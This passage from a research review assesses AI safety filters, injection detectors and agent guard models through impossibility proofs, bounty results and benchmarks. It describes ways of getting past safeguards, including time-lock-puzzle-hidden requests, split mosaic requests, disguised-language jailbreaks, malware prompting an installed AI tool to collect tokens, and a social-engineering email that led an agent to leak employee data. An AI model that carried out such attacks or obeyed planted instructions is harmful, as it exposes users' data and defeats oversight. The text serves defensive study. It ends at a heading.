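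In November 2026 GAO reported on the plans of 22 civilian agencies. Five had fully addressed the guidance GAO selected from OMB and NIST, and 17 had not. Officials cited limited staff and money among the reasons. Bracken (2026), in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, names the five as the Social Security Administration, the General Services Administration and the departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs. The headline goes too far, because GAO assessed the agencies' plans, which may not reflect the security controls they have running.

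GAO has also examined a federal monitoring programme that is meant to support zero trust. Officials at 21 of 23 agencies told GAO that they had not fully implemented the programme's network security and data protection capabilities, and several cited a lack of guidance. Agencies have found internal checks hard to install even with a presidential order and a deadline, which counts against the second part of claim D, that the burden of checking is bearable. The burden may be lighter for a company that builds an agent system from scratch, since it has no old equipment to accommodate.

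### Whether zero trust reduces breaches

None of the figures from Verizon, Mandiant or the federal auditors isolates the effect of zero trust. Mandiant recommends strict least privilege and zero-trust segmentation, which divides a network into isolated parts, but does not report how much either reduces losses.

Breach records alone can't supply that measurement. Let B mean that an organisation suffers a breach in a given year, and Z that it has zero trust. The quantity of interest is the relative risk, which Bayes' rule breaks into two parts:

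P(B | Z) / P(B | not Z) = [P(Z | B) / P(not Z | B)] × [P(not Z) / P(Z)]

The first bracket describes breached organisations, and the second describes all organisations. The same breach data can fit different conclusions, depending on how many organisations have zero trust overall. Suppose 30 percent of breached organisations had it. If 30 percent of all organisations have it, the relative risk is (30/70) × (70/30) = 1, and zero trust makes no visible difference. If half of all organisations have it, the relative risk is (30/70) × (50/50), or about 0.43, so adopters are breached at less than half the rate of non-adopters.

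Even a correct relative risk would not show that zero trust prevents breaches, because organisations that adopt it also differ from others in other ways. A bank that checks every internal request probably also patches faster, employs more security staff and trains them better. A low breach rate at such banks might be due entirely to these other measures.

Other biases make zero trust look worse than it is. Some organisations adopt it because they have been attacked, as Google did after Aurora, so adopters may be more attractive targets than most. Better monitoring also uncovers breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed. If two companies each suffer ten intrusions, and one detects eight while the other detects three, the company with better detection appears to have the worse record.

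Insurers can study this better than most, since they also have records of customers who never made a claim. In his appendix for Verizon, Martin-Vegue notes that insurers' questionnaires often reflect the risk factors they see in claims. An insurer could compare customers of similar size, industry and security spending, but it would still have to rely partly on customers' descriptions of their own controls. A yes-or-no answer about zero trust would reveal little, as the IRS ratings show.

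An experiment would be more convincing than breach statistics or surveys. A company with many offices could introduce internal checks to its offices in random order, give hired testers the same low-level account in each one, and record what they could reach. Security teams already run tests that start from an assumed break-in, so the method is familiar. The experiment would measure how far an intruder could get rather than how many real breaches occur, but it would separate the effect of the checks from the effect of the budget.

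Without evidence of this kind, advocates of zero trust can explain away almost any failure. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) says experts described zero trust as a moving target rather than an end state after the reported breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's cloud platform. If no organisation ever finishes adopting zero trust, its defenders can blame every breach on the unfinished part, though the experts' description may be sensible advice for administrators. The case for zero trust therefore rests mainly on the fact that removing a permission removes the attack paths that depend on it. This is clear without a survey, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

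### The permissions that agents inherit

For agents, claim B depends on how companies set up the agents' identities and permissions. Breach statistics do not measure this, but they do cover the accounts and tokens that agents use. In the 16 percent of organisations with the most exposed networks, a hijacked agent running under an ordinary employee's login might reach an administrator's login.

Companies are slow to correct excessive permissions. Verizon found that half of the problems with weak passwords and wrongly set permissions in outside suppliers' cloud accounts were still open after almost eight months. Many companies also don't control which AI tools their staff use. In Verizon's data, 45 percent of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15 percent a year earlier, and 67 percent of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts. Most of this use is probably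 chat rather than agents, but a company cannot apply least privilege to a tool it doesn't know about.

Agents also depend on access tokens, like the mail token in the retailer's harness. Mandiant warns that attackers collect long-lived tokens, which often remain valid after the user logs out and let attackers in without a second factor. It recommends very short lifespans, which would limit what an attacker can do with a stolen token but would not restrain a hijacked agent, because its harness can request a new one.

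Mandiant also investigated malware called QUIETVAULT that used an AI tool already installed on the victim's machine. The malware gave the tool a prepared prompt to search for configuration files, then tried to collect login tokens for two services that programmers use and copy them to a public website. Programmers routinely ask AI assistants to find configuration files, so a filter that checks prompts for dangerous content would be unlikely to block the request.

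## Theory: what a filter at the boundary can and cannot decide

More training data might teach a filter to recognise the prompt that QUIETVAULT used. Claim A is the broader claim that some hostile content will get past any filter, however good. Theorists have tried to prove this with arguments about a filter's computing power, the information available to it, attackers' ability to split a harmful task into harmless parts, and the number of attempts they can make.

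### Time-lock puzzles

A filter has to use less computing power than the model behind it, or a company might as well use the filter as its model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) base a mathematical proof on this gap in computing power in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which three cryptographers introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages into the future. The sender can create the puzzle quickly, but everyone else must do a set amount of work to solve it. Using more computers doesn't speed this up, because each step needs the result of the one before.

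The original version relies on repeated squaring. The sender multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, then picks a starting number r and a number of steps t. The key to the box is

r^(2^t) mod n

One finds it by squaring r, keeping the remainder after dividing by n, and doing this t times in all. Take n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Someone who knows only these numbers has to work through ten squarings, which give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender also knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can divide the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and keep the remainder, 4. They then only need to compute 2^4, which is 16. Anyone can factor 77, but nobody has a practical way to factor a product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long.

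Suppose an attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle, which looks like a string of random digits. A program that writes prompts makes many random choices between words, so it can use those digits to make the choices and still produce an ordinary-looking prompt. A model built for the purpose can recover the digits from the wording, solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A filter with much less time can't solve the puzzle or even detect that the prompt contains one.

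Theorem 1 shows that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a source of hostile prompts and a language model that responds to them with harmful output, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The model also behaves normally on almost all innocent prompts, so ordinary use would rarely reveal the problem.

The proof assumes that repeated squaring has no general shortcut, which nobody has proved, although decades of experience support it. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot inspect the model's internals once in use, and that the model looks for hidden requests and obeys them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct "may exhibit contrived behavior", but reply that cryptographers have seen contrived weaknesses become real ones. In 2016, for example,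 a thief used a supposedly theoretical flaw in Ethereum contracts to steal more than $60 million.

The theorem shows only that some models cannot be protected by a fast prompt filter. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates this when it concludes that the results should "always hold for any filter-based alignment system". Still, in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to prompt filters on commercial chat services with unmodified models.

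One response is to let the filter read the model's internal state, as the probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system does. Theorem 1 does not cover such a filter, but experiments would have to show whether a probe can recognise a disguised request. Giving a second stage more computing power helps less, because that stage examines only what the first has flagged.

### Harm that is hard to compute

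Output filtering is easier than input filtering because the filter sees the answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues point out that if people can easily tell which answers are harmful, an output filter is easy to build. They were interested in harder cases, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client.

To study such cases, they use a "harmfulness oracle", a function that scores every output, with zero meaning benign. The oracle represents real-world outcomes, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it while running.

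By Theorem 4, for every model M there is a second model M′, about as fast, and an oracle that scores the outputs of M′ as harmful. No efficient filter can tell these outputs from those of M, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which take much less computation to make than to open. M′ can therefore hide a message in its answer, locked in a puzzle that no efficient filter has time to solve. The oracle is a mathematical function with no time limit, so it can score the answer according to that message.

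Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object that this amounts to a covert channel between the model and the oracle. An answer counts as harmful because it contains a secret message that only the oracle can read. They add that a program that could compute harm would be a filter, so the proof has to assume that the filter cannot compute it.

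This objection seems right, and it considerably narrows the theorem's scope. Instructions for making nerve gas are dangerous because of what they plainly describe, and Theorem 4 gives no reason to think a classifier can't learn to recognise them. The theorem matters more for outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as the business plan or a shell command that runs an unfamiliar script.

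More encouragingly, Villa and colleagues also prove that if a system is split into a "creative" part that proposes answers and a "boring" part that accepts or rejects them, and each part is secure at its own job, then the combination is secure too. However, the boring part is about as complex as the creative one, and they think Ball and colleagues' result may make that unavoidable. On this view, a company can have a sound filter if it is willing to run one roughly as capable as the model.

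Other proofs reach similar conclusions without puzzles. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, adapted Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems to show that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) used Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can determine from a program's text how it will behave, for every program. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, though checking programs is difficult in practice too.

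These proofs concern the worst case. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that general safety guarantees are out of reach, but accepts that such results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. A proof that a successful attack exists also does not show how long it would take to find. Vassilev recommends looking for new attacks and updating the guardrails until finding another attack takes more resources than attackers have, and limiting the damage when one succeeds.

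### Facts outside the message

A filter with unlimited computing power would still have trouble detecting a plausible lie. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective injections now resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people. To catch one, a filter has to recognise a lie or misinformation, often without the context it needs.

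OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a follow-up to a restructuring meeting and lists a few routine tasks. It then claims that the reader's AI assistant is fully authorised to retrieve an employee's profile and should submit the employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50 percent of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new employee process.

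That figure comes from one email and one request. It measures how often the email manipulated the agent, not how often a filter would have missed the attack. OpenAI says filters between an agent and the outside world usually fail to catch attacks this well developed, but it gives no numbers. OpenAI also sells agents, so it has some interest in presenting occasional manipulation as unavoidable.

The argument doesn't depend on the numbers, though. Suppose a supplier's ticket tells the retailer's agent that finance has approved a new address for the sales export. The same sentence could be true in one ticket and false in another, and a filter that sees only the text has to treat both alike. If one such message in a hundred is false, blocking them all stops 99 genuine requests for every false one, and allowing them all lets every false one through.

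Glukhov and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which any string of characters could be a coded version of a forbidden text and just as harmful to a reader who knows the code. A filter that checks only the output, without information about which codes the reader knows, must therefore permit everything or nothing. They note that this strict result does not apply to a filter that also checks the prompt, as Cunningham and colleagues' filter does.

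Defenders of filters can also supply the filter with the sender's history, the user's calendar or the company's list of approved addresses, but this may not be enough if the attacker controls some of that information. Großmann, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) found that injection classifiers did about as well as chance against attacks that manipulate context. They argued that a fixed policy will either admit such attacks or block legitimate requests.

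OpenAI assumes that the agent will sometimes be fooled and limits what a fooled agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can hand out refunds. Some customers will lie, so a separate system caps the refunds each customer can receive. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an ability of the agent to misuse, such as sending data to a stranger. ChatGPT has a check on that ability. When it detects that the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission.

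This works well when the dangerous ability is easy to identify, as with a refund, which has an amount, or a web request, which has a destination. The equivalent limit is less obvious for an agent whose job is to edit a company's source code. OpenAI also expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost.

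### Harmless parts

Sometimes every message is truthful and harmless on its own, but the messages cause harm when combined. Isaac Asimov used this as a loophole in his fictional laws of robotics. Several robots each performed an innocent task, and together the tasks led to a poisoning. Glukhov and colleagues call the version for language models a mosaic prompt.

A harmful text w can take the form S(e₁, …, eₙ), where the e's are harmless pieces and S is the structure that joins them. An attacker can request each piece in a separate conversation and join them elsewhere. The filter may then classify every piece correctly without ever having access to S.

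However, the attacker has to know S, which seriously limits mosaic attacks. They are useful only when the pieces are hard to produce and the assembly is fairly easy. For example, a model that can write the alphabet doesn't help an attacker, even though the letters are in principle all the pieces of any forbidden document, because anyone who knows what order to put them in already has the document.

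Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested a case like this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They tried to produce programs that performed a given task but contained a deliberate security flaw, using 300 combinations of task and flaw. A strong model that would refuse to add the flaw wrote a secure program, and a weaker model that was less likely to refuse then tried to add the flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43 percent of the time together, while neither succeeded more than about 3 percent of the time alone.

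The size of the gain depended on the pair of models. Another weak model, Mistral 7B, succeeded in 24 percent of cases alone and 50 percent with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 judged the results, no security experts confirmed them, and these models are now old. But newer models would not change the basic problem. The strong model wrote only sound code, so even a perfect filter on its output would have had nothing to block.

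Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much an attacker learns from harmless answers. One model broke questions about dangerous biology and chemistry into innocent-looking ones and put them to a larger model, which had filters on its input and output. The researchers recorded the attacking model's confidence in the right answer before (p₀) and after (p₁), and defined the leakage as

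p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The first factor keeps small changes from getting large scores. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first scores 1.98 and the second 0.02.

With Mistral 7B as the attacker, average leakage in biology was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak method. The filters flagged 0.34 exchanges per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak method. In chemistry, the difference in leakage was smaller and not statistically significant.

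A provider could respond by limiting the total information its answers reveal. Glukhov and colleagues designed a mechanism that randomly withholds answers, and does so more often when the possible leakage is higher. They also proved that any such limit makes the model less useful to honest users, because the same facts help both attackers and honest users.

Another response is to have the filter read the whole conversation. That should help in principle, but the monitors tested in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) caught only 12 percent of successful attacks and flagged 15 percent of clean conversations. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that an attacker can also spread the pieces of an attack over several tools and outside agents so that none receives all of them.

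A company that runs its own agent has an advantage over a public chat provider here, because all the agent's tool calls go through one harness. But per-action verification does not solve the problem if it checks each call separately. The agent may have permission to read the salary file and to email a supplier. Reading the file and then sending the email could leak everybody's pay, and a reviewer with no record of the earlier call would approve both.

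### A thousand attempts

Even a very accurate filter can fail if attackers try often enough. Let q be the filter's false-negative rate and n the number of hostile items. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.1 percent and n = 1,000, the chance that at least one hostile item gets through is about 63 percent. To keep that chance to 1 percent over 1,000 attempts, the filter could miss only about one hostile item in 100,000.

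Independence is a strong assumption, and without it the true chance of a miss can be lower or higher than the formula predicts. If an attacker sends the same email a thousand times to a filter that always gives the same verdict, the chance of a miss stays at 0.1 percent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, because q rises with each attempt. If we don't know how the attempts are related, we can only say that the chance is between q and n × q, which here means between 0.1 percent and 100 percent. The 63 percent figure is useful as an illustration but not as a forecast.

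The formula also assumes that nobody reacts when the filter catches an attack. A filter that misses one attack in a thousand catches the other 999, and each catch is a warning. If a chat provider closed an account at the first detection, and the attacker could not open another, the attacker's chance of getting through before being caught would be only about q. Closing accounts is a much weaker defense against prompt injection, because the person who plants instructions in emails or web pages may have no account to close and can use a new address every time.

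Companies often add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 0.1 percent of attacks, independently of the other, only one attack in a million gets past both, and the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds falls to about 0.1 percent. But if the second filter misses half of what the first one misses, 0.05 percent of attacks get past both, and that chance is still 39 percent.

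*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially accurate models and models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, even though at least one of the models was right on 98.4 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

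A law exam is very different from a safety filter, so these figures shouldn't go into the formula, but they give a reason to distrust any calculation that multiplies two models' error rates. Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that it does not remove the blind spot. When both models accept a false statement, their agreement looks the same as when both are right.

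Checking every action gives defenders more chances to catch an attack, but it also creates more chances to interrupt harmless work, because the same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of harmless tool calls, an agent that needs 40 calls for a task has about an 18 percent chance of at least one wrongful block, again assuming independence.

### Judging harm and checking facts

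A tool call is text that a model outputs, so Theorem 4 also limits any program that has to decide whether a proposed action is harmful, wherever the company puts that program. The theorem is about programs, but a person who approves a shell command usually can't foresee its consequences any better. Ball and colleagues go further and argue that in some situations the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out. Großmann cites a related proof by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can always decide in advance whether an action will cause harm.

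If Theorem 4 counts against output classifiers, it also counts against a language model that reviews actions. Villa and colleagues' objection that the theorem is contrived applies equally to both, so neither critics nor defenders of filters can accept the theorem in one case and dismiss it in the other.

Theorem 4 does not apply to a rule that checks only who is acting, what the action is and where its effects go. A short program can look up whether an address is on the finance list or whether an account may delete tables. A puzzle hidden in the attachment does not affect the result, because the program does not interpret the attachment.

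Such a rule is reliable because it checks something narrower than whether an action is harmful. Glukhov and colleagues, who favour access controls of this kind, warn that a text can satisfy every fixed criterion and still be harmful. A rule can check that the sales export is going to someone on the finance list, but not whether that person should see these figures. With fixed rules, somebody has to make that judgement in advance, for a whole class of actions they haven't seen.

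## Controlled tests of input and output classifiers

A proof that attackers can beat a filter does not show how long it will take them. To measure that, Anthropic paid people to attack its filters, a practice called red-teaming. Its two papers on constitutional classifiers cover thousands of hours of these attacks and contain the best evidence that filters work.

### The first bounty programme

Sharma and colleagues needed more examples of dangerous conversations than anyone could collect by hand, so they had a language model without safety training write questions and answers for every permitted and forbidden subject in their constitution. They then translated and paraphrased these examples and applied known jailbreak techniques to them, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise a forbidden subject in unfamiliar wording. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the constitution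 and generate a new training set.

For the main test, the researchers invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that works on nearly every question in a field. About 183 people actively participated, and together they spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

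A grading model compared each answer with what an unrestricted model would write. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half of that detail, and only nine contained answers to more than six. When the graders required full detail, the most successful participant got six answers across all attempts combined. Participants got many of the better results by exploiting the grading. They reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or drew out very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected terms.

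The filter in this test also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which makes the result much less impressive, because a filter that refused everything would have done even better.

The team then built a practical version for chemical weapons. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and it increased the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. Jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time against the model alone and less than 5 percent of the time with the classifiers. But these attacks came from an automated collection, not from people trying to beat this particular filter. In the 2025 paper, only the earlier, unusable filter faced determined people, and it withstood them.

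### From separate filters to the model's internals

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues had people attack the same two-filter design, set to a practical refusal rate, and this time the attackers broke it. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the attacks worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.

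The attackers exploited the fact that each filter checked only half of the conversation. Some scattered pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and relied on the model to reassemble them, so the input filter detected nothing objectionable. Others had the model answer in disguised language that the output filter could not interpret without the question.

These tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 percent, but only 49 percent under one attack and 32.3 percent under another. The researchers did not find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

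Their remedy was the exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt. Attackers made 226,000 queries and found two high-risk vulnerabilities. Only one worked on all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find.

The exchange classifier needed 50 percent more computing power than the old design. To reduce this, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed on about 10 percent of traffic. Attackers in the bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in this two-stage version, but none of the five produced answers to all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. However, according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty results are therefore better evidence of what a motivated member of the public can do than of what a well-equipped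 specialist can do.

The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the extra computation at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a small separate classifier.

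If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. This works better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's scores are less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores are with each other. The lower correlation partly addresses the concern that a second filter will miss the same attacks as the first.

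Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic also ran the system silently on a month of real traffic, where it flagged 0.05 percent of queries.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 100,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
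|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The paper compares its refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of only 0.073 percent in their own copy of the old design, and the new design's large gain was in using less compute.

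The numbers of vulnerabilities are also small. If the old design and the exchange classifier were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would still do this well by chance about one time in four. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide between 4 and 5 percent of the time. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for a difference, because it treats the queries as independent when one attacker may send thousands of them, and because Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards during the test. The evidence that the newer designs are more robust is therefore only moderate, and much weaker than the evidence that all four are hard to break.

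These are the most useful figures available for claim A, that some hostile content gets past any filter. They confirm the claim, but they also show that a serious breach in this one field took a motivated attacker tens of hours.

The filters improved as they moved closer to the model's own computation. The original input filter examined only the prompt, the exchange classifier added the conversation, and the probe added the computation itself. Rose and colleagues similarly advised moving network checkpoints closer to what they protect. These results give some support to critics of boundary filters, but also to defenders, because the filters improved without checking any actions.

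### Detectors for planted instructions

An agent's operator has to worry about what users ask and about the emails and web pages the agent reads. Several companies offer classifiers trained to detect prompt injections in such emails and pages, and many did well in their developers' tests.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that most such tests are too easy. In a static test, researchers run a defence against a fixed collection of old attacks. Real attackers adapt, so a static test can make a weak defence look strong. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence responds to each attempt and builds on whatever came closest to working. One model trained to resist injections let through 2 percent of attacks in a static test, but 96 percent when Nasr and colleagues used an adaptive search.

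One study tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and injections, including four detectors. Its automated search for attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71 percent of the time against PIGuard. The study also included a competition in which more than 500 participants produced 123 successful injections against detectors under the strictest conditions. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks.

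The 90 percent and Anthropic's one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show how much worse injection detectors are. Anthropic counted individual queries, most of which were failed attempts on the way to a better one. Nasr and colleagues reported how often their search eventually succeeded, and it could make many attempts before it did.

Nasr and colleagues also gave their attacker plenty of computing power and the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who plants instructions in a support ticket normally gets no score, though they could practise on their own copy of a publicly available detector. The researchers deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break, so their results don't show how many hours an attacker would need.

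Three of the four detectors are small classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. Larger ones might do better, since Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers became more robust with more parameters and training data. But a larger classifier would still lack facts about the company, and many of the successful injections did not look harmful. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are still worth using because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

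### Dangerous text and dangerous effects

One injection that got past the Protect AI detector was a short note about company policy. It said that anyone who rescheduled a meeting now had to log the change by deleting a temporary tracking file, and it gave the file's number. The same text would be a routine reminder at a company with that policy, but elsewhere it might lead the agent to delete a scratch file that nobody needed, or the only copy of a contract.

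Instructions for making a nerve agent are different because the text itself is harmful, and about as dangerous in one conversation as in another. Anthropic's researchers could therefore list the forbidden subjects once and train a classifier on them. An equivalent list for agents would have to cover one company's files, staff and policies, and someone would have to keep it up to date. Flagging every such note would add false alarms, and Nasr and colleagues found that the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences they tested.

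The two kinds of attacker also need different numbers of successes. An untrained person who wants to make a weapon has to complete many steps, each of which can go wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a process has ten independent steps that all need detailed answers, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. A filter that blocks only 40 percent of the answers would therefore stop nearly every such attacker. But an attacker who wants an agent to email a customer list to a stranger may need only one success.

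Under Anthropic's scoring, an attack that got five of the eight answers did not count as a high-risk vulnerability. That is reasonable for weapons, but a fair test of an agent that can delete files would have to count each success.

### Guard models on whole agent runs

Researchers have begun to test whether guard models (separate language models that developers release as filters) can recognise dangerous behaviour by an agent. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 complete records of agent runs, each with the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and the results. Language models wrote the records, and human reviewers checked the labels. The agent did something unsafe in 497 of the runs.

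Guard models built for chat missed most of the unsafe runs. LlamaGuard3 caught 3.8 percent, Qwen3-Guard caught 0.4 percent, and the newer LlamaGuard4 caught 30.9 percent. These models may still filter chat well, since their developers trained them to recognise harmful content. But an agent that posts an unchecked summary to a public channel may not write anything harmful.

In *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a guard's performance on runs with several tool calls correlated at 0.79 with its ability to reason about structured data such as JSON, the format in which agents usually write tool calls. It hardly correlated with performance on standard benchmarks. A company that chooses a guard for its agents by its score against jailbreaks may therefore do little better than choosing at random.

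Guards built for agents caught far more of the unsafe runs in *ATBench*, but they raised many false alarms. ShieldAgent caught 81.4 percent, but only 58 percent of the runs it flagged were unsafe. GPT-5.4, a general model prompted to act as a guard, caught 87.1 percent but flagged about 40 percent of the safe runs.

Researchers usually combine these two kinds of error in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

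Recall is the share of unsafe runs that the guard flags, and precision is the share of flagged runs that are unsafe. F1, which combines the two, is easy to misread. A guard that flagged every run in *ATBench* would be useless, but it would have perfect recall and an F1 of 66 percent, close to ShieldAgent's 67.7 percent.

*AgentDoG2* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a harder version with runs that average 49 tool calls. It also tested guards on three collections of single tool calls, two of them from *ToolSafe* (2026), an earlier project on guards of this kind. Each guard is given the run so far and the proposed call but not its result, as it would be when screening calls before they run. The table shows each guard's recall on safe or unsafe calls, whichever is lower, averaged over the three collections, so a guard can't score well by flagging everything or nothing.

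| Guard | F1, short runs | F1, long runs | Lower recall, single calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 7.3% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.8% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 77.5% | 67.8% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53.1% | 66.8% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 63.7% | 79.2% | 89.8% |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters | 76.7% | 69.7% | 94.0% |
| Flagging everything | 66% | about 57% | 0% |

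The AgentDoG row combines two guards that Liu and colleagues trained themselves, one for whole runs and one for single calls. The team works at the laboratory that produced *ATBench* and generated the training runs with the same software as the long test runs, though from separate source material. This may have given their guards an advantage on whole runs.

Judging a single call with its history seems easier than judging a long run as a whole. But a classifier with a good score can still raise many false alarms. On the collection where unsafe calls were rarest, GPT-6.1-Sol recognised at least 84.9 percent of both the safe and the unsafe calls, but its F1 was only 35.5 percent. Those figures imply a precision of about 22 percent, so nearly four in five of its alarms were false.

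In another collection, AgentDoG's guard for single calls wrongly flagged about 4 percent of safe calls. At that rate, if the errors were independent, an agent that needed 49 calls would have about an 86 percent chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. Ordinary work probably contains fewer borderline calls than a benchmark does, so the real figure should be lower.

Some runs are unsafe even though they contain no wrong call. In the long test, some agents fail to do something required, such as revoking temporary access when they have finished with it. Checking each call before it runs cannot catch this unless something else tracks what the agent still has to do.

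### A guard in a running agent

Most of these tests use finished records, but Liu and colleagues also ran live agents with and without their guard for single calls. They first hardened an agent by revising its harness and retraining its model, which reduced the success rate of their manipulation attacks from 65.8 to 28.0 percent. Adding the guard lowered it to 21.4 percent. After a second round of hardening, the guard only reduced the rate from 25.7 to 24.2 percent. On another set of attacks, the guard halved the success rate from 7.4 to 3.7 percent.

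The guard had almost no effect on how well the agent did ordinary tasks, but the first round of hardening lowered the agent's score on a standard test of tool use from 75.3 to 66.7 percent. Liu and colleagues' claim that their system preserves the agent's usefulness therefore seems overstated.

This is fairly direct evidence on the first part of claim D, that checking each action catches what other defences miss. The guard caught some attacks that had got through, but about one manipulation attack in five still succeeded, and most of the improvement came from the hardening. A guard of this kind is a language model that judges whether an action is safe, so the result provides little evidence about fixed rules.

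Guards can also catch mistakes that involve no attacker. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested agents on 580 scenarios and found that the most common failure among stronger models was leaving out a required tool call. A guardrail that intervened while the agent was working rescued 19.9 percent of the failures, with a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. These results are relevant to claim C, that harm can start inside with no hostile input, although a failed task is not always harmful.

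*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) applies the idea behind Anthropic's probe to agents. It describes a monitor that uses the model's internal states to score a whole run, because the danger can depend on how requests, tool results and actions relate. Such a monitor might detect that a model is following a stranger's instructions even if each action looks normal, but it could not determine who is on the finance list.

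### From test runs to company systems

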